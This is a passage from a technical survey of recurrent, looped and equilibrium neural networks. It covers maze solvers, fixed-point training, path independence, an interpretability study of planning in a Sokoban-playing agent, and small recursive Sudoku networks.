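| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

DT-Net reached a fixed point in only 15 of 600 runs, all on mazes of the training size. Yet it had solved every maze of these sizes in the earlier test. PI-Net reached a fixed point every time, including on 69×69 mazes, where some of its answers were wrong. The researchers found no correlation between the type of long-run behavior and accuracy.

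DT-Net can alternate between two states while the decoded path stays the same. A state contains far more numbers than the picture of the path, so many different states decode to the same picture. Training compares only that picture with the solution, so it does not favor any of these states over the others.

This undermines the usual rule of stopping when the residual is small. In a two-point cycle, the residual is the distance between the two points, so it levels off above zero. If the threshold is below that level, the network keeps running until it reaches its iteration limit, even though it may have had the right answer for thousands of iterations. Checking whether the decoded answer has stopped changing would avoid the problem, as would the constraint of Bear and colleagues, which rules out cycles.

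Some methods for training equilibrium networks compute the gradient by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in a network that gives correct answers, because its state may cycle instead of settling.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

Networks trained on mazes without loops unsurprisingly fail on mazes with them, so the researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with varying percolation. They used DT-Net again but replaced PI-Net, whose training code they found hard to adapt, with a simpler equilibrium network called IT-Net. For comparison, they trained a 30-layer feed-forward network. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

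Raising percolation from 0 to 0.01 in training sharply increased accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A 9×9 maze of this kind has 16 walls that could be removed, so a percolation of 0.01 puts at least one loop in about 15 percent of the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues suggest that training on mazes with loops pushes the network toward a different kind of method that can handle them.

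That method carries over less well to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when trained on loop-free mazes, but as percolation in the training mazes rose, both DT-Net and IT-Net became worse at extrapolating to larger sizes. Their outputs also became less consistent, and the researchers couldn't match them to any known algorithm. Accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. The two networks generalized about equally well overall despite their different designs and training methods, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the choice of network.

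Teaching a network the steps of a maze search may not help it generalize. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* (2026) describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to reproduce the steps of classical search strategies on mazes. The networks reproduced the steps on test mazes, but they generalized worse than networks trained only on the final answer, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology.

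Knutson and colleagues conclude that these networks "partially" learned an algorithm, by which they mean a correct and interpretable one that scales to harder problems. The published DT-Net comes closest, but dead-end filling is correct only on mazes without loops, and DT-Net fails on some loop-free mazes when the start isn't a dead end. The researchers wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data, and suggest that DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops may come from having learned the wrong goal. They trained many other networks and found no clear evidence that any had learned an algorithm.

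## Equilibrium models and independence from the starting state

Anil and colleagues developed PI-Net while studying why extra iterations help some networks and harm others. They proposed that the networks that benefit reach the same final state from any starting state. They tested this on equilibrium models, which take their answer from a fixed point, a state that further iteration doesn't change. Knutson and colleagues found that PI-Net reached a fixed point in every maze run they analyzed.

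### Solving for the fixed point

The deep equilibrium model of Bai and colleagues has no set number of iterations. Its output comes from a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*; x)

and any method of finding that state will do. At a fixed point, the function g(z) = f(z; x) − z equals zero, so standard root-finding methods apply. Newton's method estimates how fast g changes and jumps to where it should reach zero. For the averaging rule, z → (z + 1)/2, it gets from 9 to the fixed point at 1 in a single step, whereas plain iteration is still 0.8 percent away after ten.

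In a network, the rate of change of g is a matrix with a row and a column for every number in the state, which is too large to compute at each step. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which roughly estimates the matrix's inverse from the steps already taken. Many later models use Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to produce the next one. A solver can also find fixed points that repel nearby states, which plain iteration would almost never reach.

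Training needs to know how z* would change if a weight w changed slightly. Ordinary backpropagation works backward through every iteration, so it has to store them all. Implicit differentiation uses only the fact that the equation must still hold after the change. Zucchet and Sacramento (2022), in *Beyond backpropagation*, trace its use in neural networks to the late 1980s and give a short derivation. Applied to the fixed-point equation, it starts by differentiating both sides with respect to w:

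dz*/dw = J · dz*/dw + ∂f/∂w

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each number the block puts out depends on each number in the state it receives. The last term is the direct effect of the weight on one application of the block. Collecting terms gives

dz*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂w

where I is the identity matrix. Everything on the right can be computed at z*, so the computer can discard the steps that led there.

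The averaging rule is the case f(z; x) = wz + x with w and x both 0.5. At the fixed point, raising w by 0.01 raises the output of one application by 0.01. Each later application adds half as much as the one before, for a total increase of about 0.02. The formula gives this total in one step by dividing 0.01 by 1 − 0.5.

For a network, the division means solving a second large system of equations. A common shortcut replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I, which counts only the direct effect. In the example, this gives the right direction but half the size. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses the shortcut to train language models with up to 770 million parameters. Its effect on performance seems to vary. Anil and colleagues cite work that found no loss. However, *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) reports that the shortcut made training 2.8 times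 faster but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, from 93.2 to 88.1 percent.

Equilibrium models save memory but not time. In one language-modeling comparison by Bai and colleagues, an equilibrium model performed about as well as a 16-layer transformer of similar size while using 2.7 gigabytes of training memory instead of 8.5. Their method took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer.

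### When there is only one fixed point

The equation z* = f(z*; x) may have no solution, one solution or many. It has exactly one if the block is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some number r below 1. Most equilibrium models aren't built to guarantee this, and Sato and Iiduka show how ordinary components can prevent it. They point to the shortcuts that Bear and colleagues also had to replace, and to normalization, which divides by the spread of the values and can stretch differences more than 300-fold when that spread is close to zero. Bai and colleagues found that their solver needed more steps as training went on, and suggested that the block was increasingly stretching differences.

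Sato and Iiduka rebuilt an image classifier from components with a limited stretch. With r at most 0.03, training was 4.75 times faster, but accuracy fell from 93.2 to 90.5 percent. That limit is extremely strict, since each iteration removes at least 97 percent of the remaining distance and the solver stops after two steps. With a limit of 14.4, which guarantees nothing, accuracy was 93.7 percent. Iteration itself needn't restrict what a network can compute. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) proves that repeating a simple, well-behaved update can produce any locally Lipschitz function (roughly, one with no jumps or infinitely steep slopes), and gives the exact conditions.

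Anil and colleagues left their networks unconstrained because they didn't know whether enforcing a contraction would limit what the networks could learn. Without that constraint, any of the networks could have learned several fixed points for the same problem.

### The path independence hypothesis

A network is path independent if it ends in the same long-run behavior from every starting state. Anil and colleagues hypothesize that, among networks that fit their training data, path-independent ones are better at using extra iterations at test time to improve accuracy.

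They compare gradient descent on a convex function with a weather simulation. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent moves toward the bottom from any starting point. It needs more steps when the bowl is long and narrow, and extra steps bring it closer to the bottom. A weather simulation carries today's conditions forward in time. Running Tuesday's forecast for another three days produces a forecast for Friday without improving the one for Tuesday.

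The comparison with gradient descent is only an analogy, because a path-independent network has to reach the same end state for a given problem wherever it starts, but it doesn't have to follow a gradient or represent an objective. Anil and colleagues say that such a network only has to learn "where to stop", while a standard network has to learn the whole computation that leads to the answer.

Path independence requires weight sharing, because a network with separate weights for each layer can't keep iterating past its last layer and so has no long-run behavior. It also requires input injection, because without it, a final state that didn't depend on the starting state couldn't depend on the problem either. Even with injection, the problem can lose influence inside the loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that the old state can partly cancel the input when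 the two are added, and removes the component of the state that cancels it.

Labovich proves that with injection, an attracting fixed point doesn't move when the starting state changes slightly. The proof is local and doesn't establish the size of the basin, so a distant start could still lead somewhere else. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports that, in practice, extra conditioning lets a puzzle solver succeed from a fresh start but can fail when the solver starts from a saved wrong state.

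### The Asymptotic Alignment score

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues start the network on one problem from the final state of another. For two problems, x₁ and x₂, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on both problems from its usual starting state, often all zeros. Call the final states a₁ and a₂.
2. Run it on x₁ again, but start from a₂. Run it on x₂ again, but start from a₁. Call the new final states b₁ and b₂.
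3. Compare the direction of a₁ with that of b₁, and the direction of a₂ with that of b₂, using cosine similarity. This equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
4. Average the two results.

The main experiments used ten different starting states for each problem. The score compares the directions of states, not the distances between them, because distances depend on scale. If two networks behaved identically but one had state vectors twice as long, a distance measure would rate that one as less path independent.

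Swapped states are only a sample of the possible starting states, so the researchers also used an optimizer to search for ones that would lead the network furthest off course. The table shows the results for one path-dependent and one path-independent network on each task.

| Network and task | Score | Accuracy (%) | Score after search | Accuracy after search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, 13×13 mazes | 0.32 | 87.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
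| Path independent, 13×13 mazes | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Path dependent, 64-bit strings | 0.62 | 66.7 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Path independent, 64-bit strings | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the path-dependent networks ran for at most 11 or 12 iterations, where their accuracy was highest, while the path-independent ones could run for 500. Some of the difference may arise because the path-dependent networks had fewer iterations in which the influence of the starting state could fade.

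### Correlations and interventions

Anil and colleagues trained many networks on 32-bit strings, varying the number of training iterations, the learning rate, the solver and the way they computed gradients. They tested the networks on strings of 16 to 256 bits with 512 solver iterations, 16 times as many as the deepest networks had used in training. Networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate at every length. Path-independent networks kept improving with more iterations, while path-dependent ones got worse when run for more iterations than in training, even on 32-bit strings.

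The same pattern appeared on mazes and on three other tasks: classifying blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying labels on graphs. The evidence is scatter plots with fitted lines but no correlation coefficients. On mazes, the shallow networks again ran for far fewer iterations than the deep ones. The correlations could also have another cause, since a learning rate that makes training go well might improve both the score and the accuracy.

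The researchers therefore retrained 12 of the bit-string networks in three ways, keeping everything else the same:

- **Mixed starts.** About half of the training examples started from zeros and half from random noise.
- **Random depth.** The number of iterations varied during training, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the other six.
- **Alignment penalty.** The network solved each problem from three random starts, and the loss increased when the final states pointed the same way.

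The first two changes raised both the alignment score and accuracy. The penalty lowered both, and the penalized networks stayed close to the other networks' trend line. Some networks trained with mixed starts and only six iterations did poorly at their training depth, with low alignment scores, but reached perfect accuracy on 32-bit strings and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings when they ran for longer.

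These interventions make it more likely that path independence matters in its own right, but they cover a single task, and none changes path independence alone. Training at random depths also directly prepares a network to run for different numbers of iterations. The penalty pulls apart states that should encode the same answer, which could hurt accuracy for other reasons.

Viakhirev and colleagues later ran a related intervention on other tasks, adding a training term that penalizes the size of the last update and so pushes the network's answer toward a fixed point. Removing the term from their own network cut its accuracy from 34 to 3 percent on Sudoku puzzles harder than those it was trained on. Adding it to a generic looped network raised accuracy from 12 to 88 percent on sums with unusually long carries. A third network, which lacked the connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes,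 settled more strongly than any other but solved no puzzles. These experiments concern settling from one starting state, so they support the hypothesis only indirectly.

### Single problems and limit cycles

The link between path independence and accuracy also holds for individual problems. Anil and colleagues computed a separate alignment score for each of 1,500 bit strings, using the networks trained with mixed starts. The networks mostly answered correctly on strings with high scores. A user who doesn't know the right answer could therefore run a network from several starts and distrust its answer if the final states differ.

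The results fell into three groups. The state reached a fixed point in the first and a limit cycle in the second, and both groups had high scores and high accuracy. In the third, the state diverged, and both the score and accuracy were low. Nearly all of the path dependence in these networks came from divergence, so this analysis provides little evidence about networks that settle on different answers from different starting states.

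A path-independent network can still end in a limit cycle, because the definition requires only the same long-run behavior from every starting state. One maze network with an alignment score of 0.99 ended in a cycle on many mazes under plain iteration. Its accuracy was 99.98 percent with plain iteration and 99.97 percent with Broyden's method. The two methods could also end in different places, which the definition allows because it concerns the starting state and not the solver.

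The score handles cycles less well than the definition does. It compares one final state with another, and two runs on the same cycle can stop at different points. It worked here because the gaps between states on a cycle were only 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the length of the state. A network that swung between two very different states could get a low score even if every starting state led to the same cycle.

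A network doesn't need to settle during training either. Anil and colleagues trained one equilibrium model with approximate gradients, and its residual on 9×9 mazes was still 11.8 after the 40 steps allowed. On 25×25 mazes, with up to 400 steps, the residual fell to 0.016 and accuracy was 99.9 percent.

Geiping and colleagues use "path independence" even more loosely, to mean that their language model shows the same fixed points, orbits or steady drifts whatever the starting state. A drifting state never converges, so path independence in this sense doesn't guarantee that more iterations will bring the network closer to an answer.

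## A Sokoban-playing agent that plans better when made to wait

The networks for mazes and chess puzzles give one answer after they finish iterating. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has to move while it is still iterating, and an early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have found that one such agent solves more puzzles when they make it wait a few steps before its first move. They have also traced how it forms plans in far more detail than anyone has for the maze solvers, and some of them conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself optimizes.

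### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull one, so a box in a corner stays there forever. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. In this drawing, A is the agent, B is a box, T is a target and dots are open floor.

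```
###########
#....######
#....######
#..ABT..BT#
#....######
#....######
###########
```

If the agent steps right, it immediately pushes the near box onto a target, but that box then blocks the corridor. The agent can only push it deeper, so the far box can never reach its target. To solve the level, the agent has to walk around the near box and push it up or down, out of the way. It can then enter the corridor, push the far box onto its target and come back for the near one.

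### An agent with no planner built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. Like the maze solvers, it holds a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them mostly from neighboring squares, but it also has learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

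The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers into a recurrent block and runs the block for three iterations before each move, or nine layers of computation. The network receives the board again at every iteration (input injection). Its state carries over between moves, so by the tenth move it has gone through 30 iterations. A final stage turns the state into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

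The agent learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. This kind of training is called model-free because the agent, unlike AlphaZero, isn't given the rules of the game or a procedure for trying out moves in advance.

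After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large feed-forward network solved 96 percent, and three agents with built-in planning structures solved between 56 and 84 percent. When the levels had seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by only 3.5 percent.

Reusing the same weights wasn't essential to this performance. On a harder set of levels, a version with nine different layers, run once per move, learned more slowly but eventually solved 94 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for DRC(3,3). The nine-layer version also carried its state from move to move, so it still had a loop.

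Guez and colleagues tested for three behaviors they expected of any planner: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from limited data, and performing better with more time to compute. They did not look for a planning mechanism inside the network.

### What waiting does

To test the third behavior, Guez and colleagues made the agent's moves have no effect for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agent saw the same board at each of these steps while its internal state kept changing. With this extra time, it solved about 5 percent more medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times. An ordinary LSTM network, without the grid-shaped state, did not improve.

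In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and repeated the experiment. Six waiting steps, or 18 extra iterations, raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting turned 6.9 percent of levels from failures into successes but 2.2 percent from successes into failures, and results declined slightly after about 16 waiting steps.

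Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at levels that the agent solved with six waiting steps but failed without them. In these levels, the agent without waiting steps pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, much earlier than it usually did. Waiting prevented this mistake, which suggests that the agent had been taking an easy point before its plan was complete.

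Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a third DRC(3,3) on 200 levels like the one in the drawing. The agent solved none of them without waiting and the vast majority when made to wait. On a related set of levels, the number of waiting steps it needed to solve at least half rose with corridor length, from none at length 2 to two at length 10 and three at length 14.

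Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of waiting developed within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. After about 200 million steps, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the agent was getting better at delaying by itself.

The trained agent sometimes delays by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60 percent or more of the levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and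 standing still replaced much of the circling.

Training therefore seems to reward the agent for delaying while its plan is unfinished. But the agent may not be deciding to think for longer. The researchers tried to detect from the network's state whether it was in a cycle and did little better than guessing.

Extra iterations also help with some larger levels, but not many. The network's final stage works only on 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small readout that works at any size. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. Most collections of levels stopped benefiting after two to four waiting steps, although one level needed 128.

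### Reading the plan from the state

Both groups used linear probes to find out what changes while the agent waits. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they contain particular information. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

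Using the network's state at a square and its immediate neighbors, the box probe had an F1 score of about 0.93 for each direction, where 1 means finding every push in that direction with no false alarms. A probe that used the picture of the board instead scored about 0.41, so most of the information came from the network's own computation. The box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

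The plan looks like a set of arrows drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues also used probes to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes using the board alone, so the network apparently doesn't store a list of moves such as "left, left, up".

The arrows become more accurate with each iteration as the agent waits. In the corridor levels, the first arrows lead the agent straight into the nearest box. Another chain of arrows grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the first box aside. In other levels, chains of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time until they meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once.

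The experimenters also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five published examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in three examples and stayed on the longer route in two. These are selected examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

### Changing the plan

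A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they control the agent's behavior. Each answer a probe can give corresponds to a direction in activation space, and adding that direction to the state at one square writes the answer there. The team built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route.

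After edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent of the second. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 percent of the first set and 4.1 percent of the second. In the corridor levels, writing in an arrow into the corridor entrance, or an arrow for pushing the first box aside, could make the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed when it did not wait.

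Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits at random moments in hard levels, where the agent has more to take into account. Editing the plan for a box changed the agent's next move as intended in 49 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. Edits to the agent's own planned path succeeded much less often, probably because that path depends mostly on where the boxes need to go. When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

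These experiments show that the plan controls the agent's moves, but not how the network forms the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar plan representation in a feed-forward network, which has no loop. That network computed its plan from scratch at every move, so it gained nothing from waiting.

### How the circuit builds and prunes a path

In a later study of the weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read much of the plan without probes. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers in the shape of the board. In 59 of them, high values mark the paths of boxes or the agent. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

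To test these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The success rate fell by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41 percent.

They then worked out how the weights between these channels build a plan:

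1. **Starting a path.** Weights that process the board activate a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extending it.** A box pushed right from one square lands on the next square to the right, so the weights pass activation from the first square to the second. This extends a path forward from a box. Other weights pass activation the opposite way and extend a path backward from a target. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn.
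3. **Stopping it.** Walls and targets add negative values that keep the path from spilling past them.
4. **Pruning it.** The extension weights spread negative values as well as positive ones. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along it and weakens it square by square.
5. **Choosing a direction.** The channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest one wins.

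The extension weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. The agent learned this from reward alone.

One 20×20 level shows how this pruning happens. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning. After the path hit a wall, negative values spread back toward the junction, the path weakened, and the other branch replaced it and led to a solution. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall.

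They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading 85 percent of the time in channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, but only 49 percent of the time in channels for more immediate pushes, where negative values also come from the competition between directions.

That competition applies only to the short-term channels, so the long-term ones can store a push to the right on a square where the agent will first push another box down. In a level with two equally good routes, one route's activation was slightly stronger and suppressed the other's within two steps. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both routes active.

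The weights that produce this competition had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training. Four networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and extension weights, and most showed the same competition.

### Signal strength as a value estimate

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that the network uses activation strength to rate the options in its search. Targets raise the activation, obstacles lower it, and the extension weights carry both effects along the path to the square where the network has to choose. The researchers compare activation strength to a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from each available action.

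The comparison is loose. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so a proper estimate would rate a long route below a short one. The researchers tested this by loading two unfinished routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The activation doesn't seem to measure length. In normal play the network usually picks short routes because they connect first and then suppress competing routes.

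The network also outputs an explicit estimate of future reward, which the training method uses. The network can't use this estimate to choose between routes, because it never feeds the estimate back into its state. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could predict the estimate almost perfectly from the average activation over the whole board. The estimate probably reflects roughly how many squares the plan covers.

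### Whether this is search

The two studies led by Taufeeque reached different conclusions. The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They found no separate values for competing plans, and the amount of waiting a level needed was only weakly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve that level.

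The 2025 paper concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer with an internal planning process and a learned value function. Its main new evidence is the circuit that extends, prunes and chooses paths.

This circuit generates pieces of routes. Several grow at once, and two routes for the same box can coexist for a few iterations, but nobody has found a set of complete solutions for all four boxes in the network. The network compares directions on a single square, using the same activations that represent the route. A chess program, by contrast, has an evaluation function that can rate any position, including one the program would never have considered.

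No known part of the network rates a solution as a whole either. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. In one level, it keeps swapping two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other.

A skeptic could describe everything above without mentioning search, as the result of a few learned local rules: continue a path in its current direction, weaken it if it hits a wall, and keep the strongest direction on each square. These rules don't require any part of the network to consider a route and judge it.

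These rules would also account for the waiting experiments. Activation moves about one square per layer, so information from the end of a long corridor takes more iterations to reach the entrance. Waiting improves the plan because it gives the chains time to grow longer and meet. Editing the arrows changes the agent's moves because the arrows control the moves, whatever process produced them. The apparent backtracking is negative activation spreading through the same weights as positive activation.

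The agent's failures support this reading. In one family of levels, the agent only has to push boxes along a winding path through parallel lanes. It solves these levels up to 15×15 and fails on every larger one, however long it waits. In one large level, the 2025 study found that activation faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the plan never reached the far end. Multiplying some weights by 1.2 let the agent solve winding levels up to 25×25, while larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. An ordinary search program may run out of time or memory on a long route, but it doesn't lose the route to a fading signal. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan wins for no apparent reason.

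The skeptical description may well be accurate, but it doesn't rule out search. A grid of cells that exchange messages only with their neighbors can find the shortest path through a maze by breadth-first search. The test is whether the rules together produce alternatives and select among them by something related to success. The maze solver DT-Net appears to have learned dead-end filling, which never compares routes. The Sokoban agent develops rival routes with different strengths and drops the weaker ones, and the experiments show that both the competition and the pruning affect the result.

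The way the agent plans a single box's route fits the 2024 definition of search fairly well, if activation strength counts as an evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is harder to meet because it requires an explicitly represented objective, and the only score in the known circuit is the route's activation strength. Stronger evidence of such an objective would be a separate component that rates routes, which experimenters could edit to change the network's choice without changing the routes.

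## Small recursive networks for Sudoku and mazes

Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules without knowing the solution, so Sudoku is a useful test of whether a network searches for an answer. Since 2025, several groups have trained very small recurrent-depth networks on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and some of these networks solve nearly every test puzzle. Researchers disagree about whether the networks improve an answer step by step or jump between guesses until one is right.

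### Two states in a nested loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a 27-million-parameter network of that name, or HRM. It has two latent states that change at different rates:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here f_L and f_H are four-layer transformers with separate weights, and x is the puzzle, which is an input to every low-level update. The network updates the low-level state z_L twice, updates the high-level state z_H once, and then repeats this cycle once. These six updates, or 24 layers of computation, make up one segment. An output layer then decodes z_H into an answer, and the next segment starts from the final z_L and z_H. Sixteen segments total 384 layers.

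Wang and colleagues had a practical motivation for the design as well as a biological one. They argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early, after which more iterations change nothing. In HRM, each change to z_H gives the low-level loop a new point to settle toward, so the computation can continue longer.

Each segment ends with its own loss and weight update. The two states are then detached, so no gradient goes back into earlier segments. Within a segment, the gradient passes only through the last update of each state. This shortcut, also used in some equilibrium models, replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I and assumes that the states have reached a fixed point.

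A halting head, a small extra output, estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping has a value of 1 if the current answer is completely right and 0 otherwise. The value of continuing is the higher of the two values after the next segment. During training, a new puzzle normally replaces the current one in the batch once the estimated value of stopping exceeds that of continuing.

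Wang and colleagues also built the two benchmarks that later researchers adopted. Sudoku-Extreme has about 423,000 test puzzles and 1,000 training puzzles, which they multiplied by relabeling digits and rearranging the grid. A good conventional solver has to backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. Maze-Hard has 30×30 mazes with shortest paths of more than 110 steps. HRM solved 55.0 percent of the Sudoku puzzles and 74.5 percent of the mazes, while an ordinary transformer of the same size with the same training data solved none. On a larger Sudoku training set, a version of HRM trained with at most 8 segments kept improving when it ran for 16.

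Wang and colleagues decoded the network's intermediate states as it worked on a Sudoku puzzle. The sequence of grids reminded them of depth-first search, which follows one line of guesses until it fails and then backs up. They offered this as a first impression from a few pictures.

### One network instead of two

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argued that HRM was needlessly complicated and that its training relied on a false assumption. The gradient shortcut requires the network to have reached a fixed point, but HRM applies it after only four updates. Even in the longer run that Wang's group published as evidence of convergence, the residuals stayed clearly above zero.

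The replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), uses a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters for both jobs. It stores a current answer y and a working state z, and each segment goes as follows:

1. Update z six times from the puzzle, the answer and the old z.
2. Update y once from the old y and the new z. The puzzle is missing from this input, which is how the network can tell the two jobs apart.
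3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in all, and send the gradient back through the whole of the third round.

A segment therefore has 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers of computation. The halting head predicts only whether the current answer is right, which removes the extra pass that HRM needed to estimate the value of continuing.

TRM solved 87.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme and 85.3 percent of Maze-Hard, but with different versions of the network. The Sudoku version mixes information between cells with a fixed set of learned weights and solved no mazes. The maze version uses attention, the usual transformer mechanism, and solved 74.7 percent of the Sudoku puzzles.

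Jolicoeur-Martineau tested changes one at a time on Sudoku. Going back to HRM's gradient shortcut had the largest effect, cutting accuracy from 87.4 to 56.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 82.4 percent with separate networks for the two jobs, 79.5 percent with four layers instead of two, and 71.9 percent with a single state in place of y and z. Replacing the loop with a solver that looks for a true fixed point slowed training and lowered accuracy, so Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

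The repeated segments may also matter more than the nested two-state loop inside them. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles. Training over several segments raised accuracy on those puzzles from 19 to 39 percent, while the loop added only about three percentage points over an ordinary transformer used in the same way.

### From 2.6 to 84.8 percent

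Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) extended this comparison in *Equilibrium Reasoners* by starting with an ordinary feed-forward network and adding one ingredient at a time until it was very close to TRM. All the figures are for Sudoku-Extreme.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Layers of computation | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 105.6 | 42 | 93.8 | 2.6 |
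| Shared weights | 5.0 | 42 | 94.5 | 32.6 |
| 16 segments, with a weight update after each | 5.0 | 672 | 94.9 | 74.7 |
| Two states | 5.0 | 672 | 99.3 | 76.5 |
| Learned halting in training | 5.0 | 672 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

The feed-forward network had mostly memorized its training puzzles. Sharing weights helped only when the repeated block was small. With 42 layers of computation in every case, repeating a 21-layer block twice gave 3.3 percent, repeating a 6-layer block seven times gave 4.8, and repeating a 2-layer block 21 times gave 32.6.

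The jump to 74.7 percent depended on when the weights changed. A run 16 times as long with a loss only at the end reached 51.8 percent. Adding a loss after every segment, but still changing the weights only once at the end, reached 47.1 percent. Huang and colleagues think the early losses train the network to produce a finished answer from states that are still far from one. When the weights change after each segment, the next segment starts from a state the network reached and continues with the improved weights.

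Learned halting lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy, because puzzles the network could already solve left the batch and made room for harder ones. This gain depends on the halting signal being a prediction. When the training program instead stopped each puzzle as soon as the answer was correct, test accuracy fell to 13.6 percent and the network came to rely on little more than one segment. The second state adds only two points in the table, but with learned halting it raised accuracy from 73.9 to 84.8 percent.

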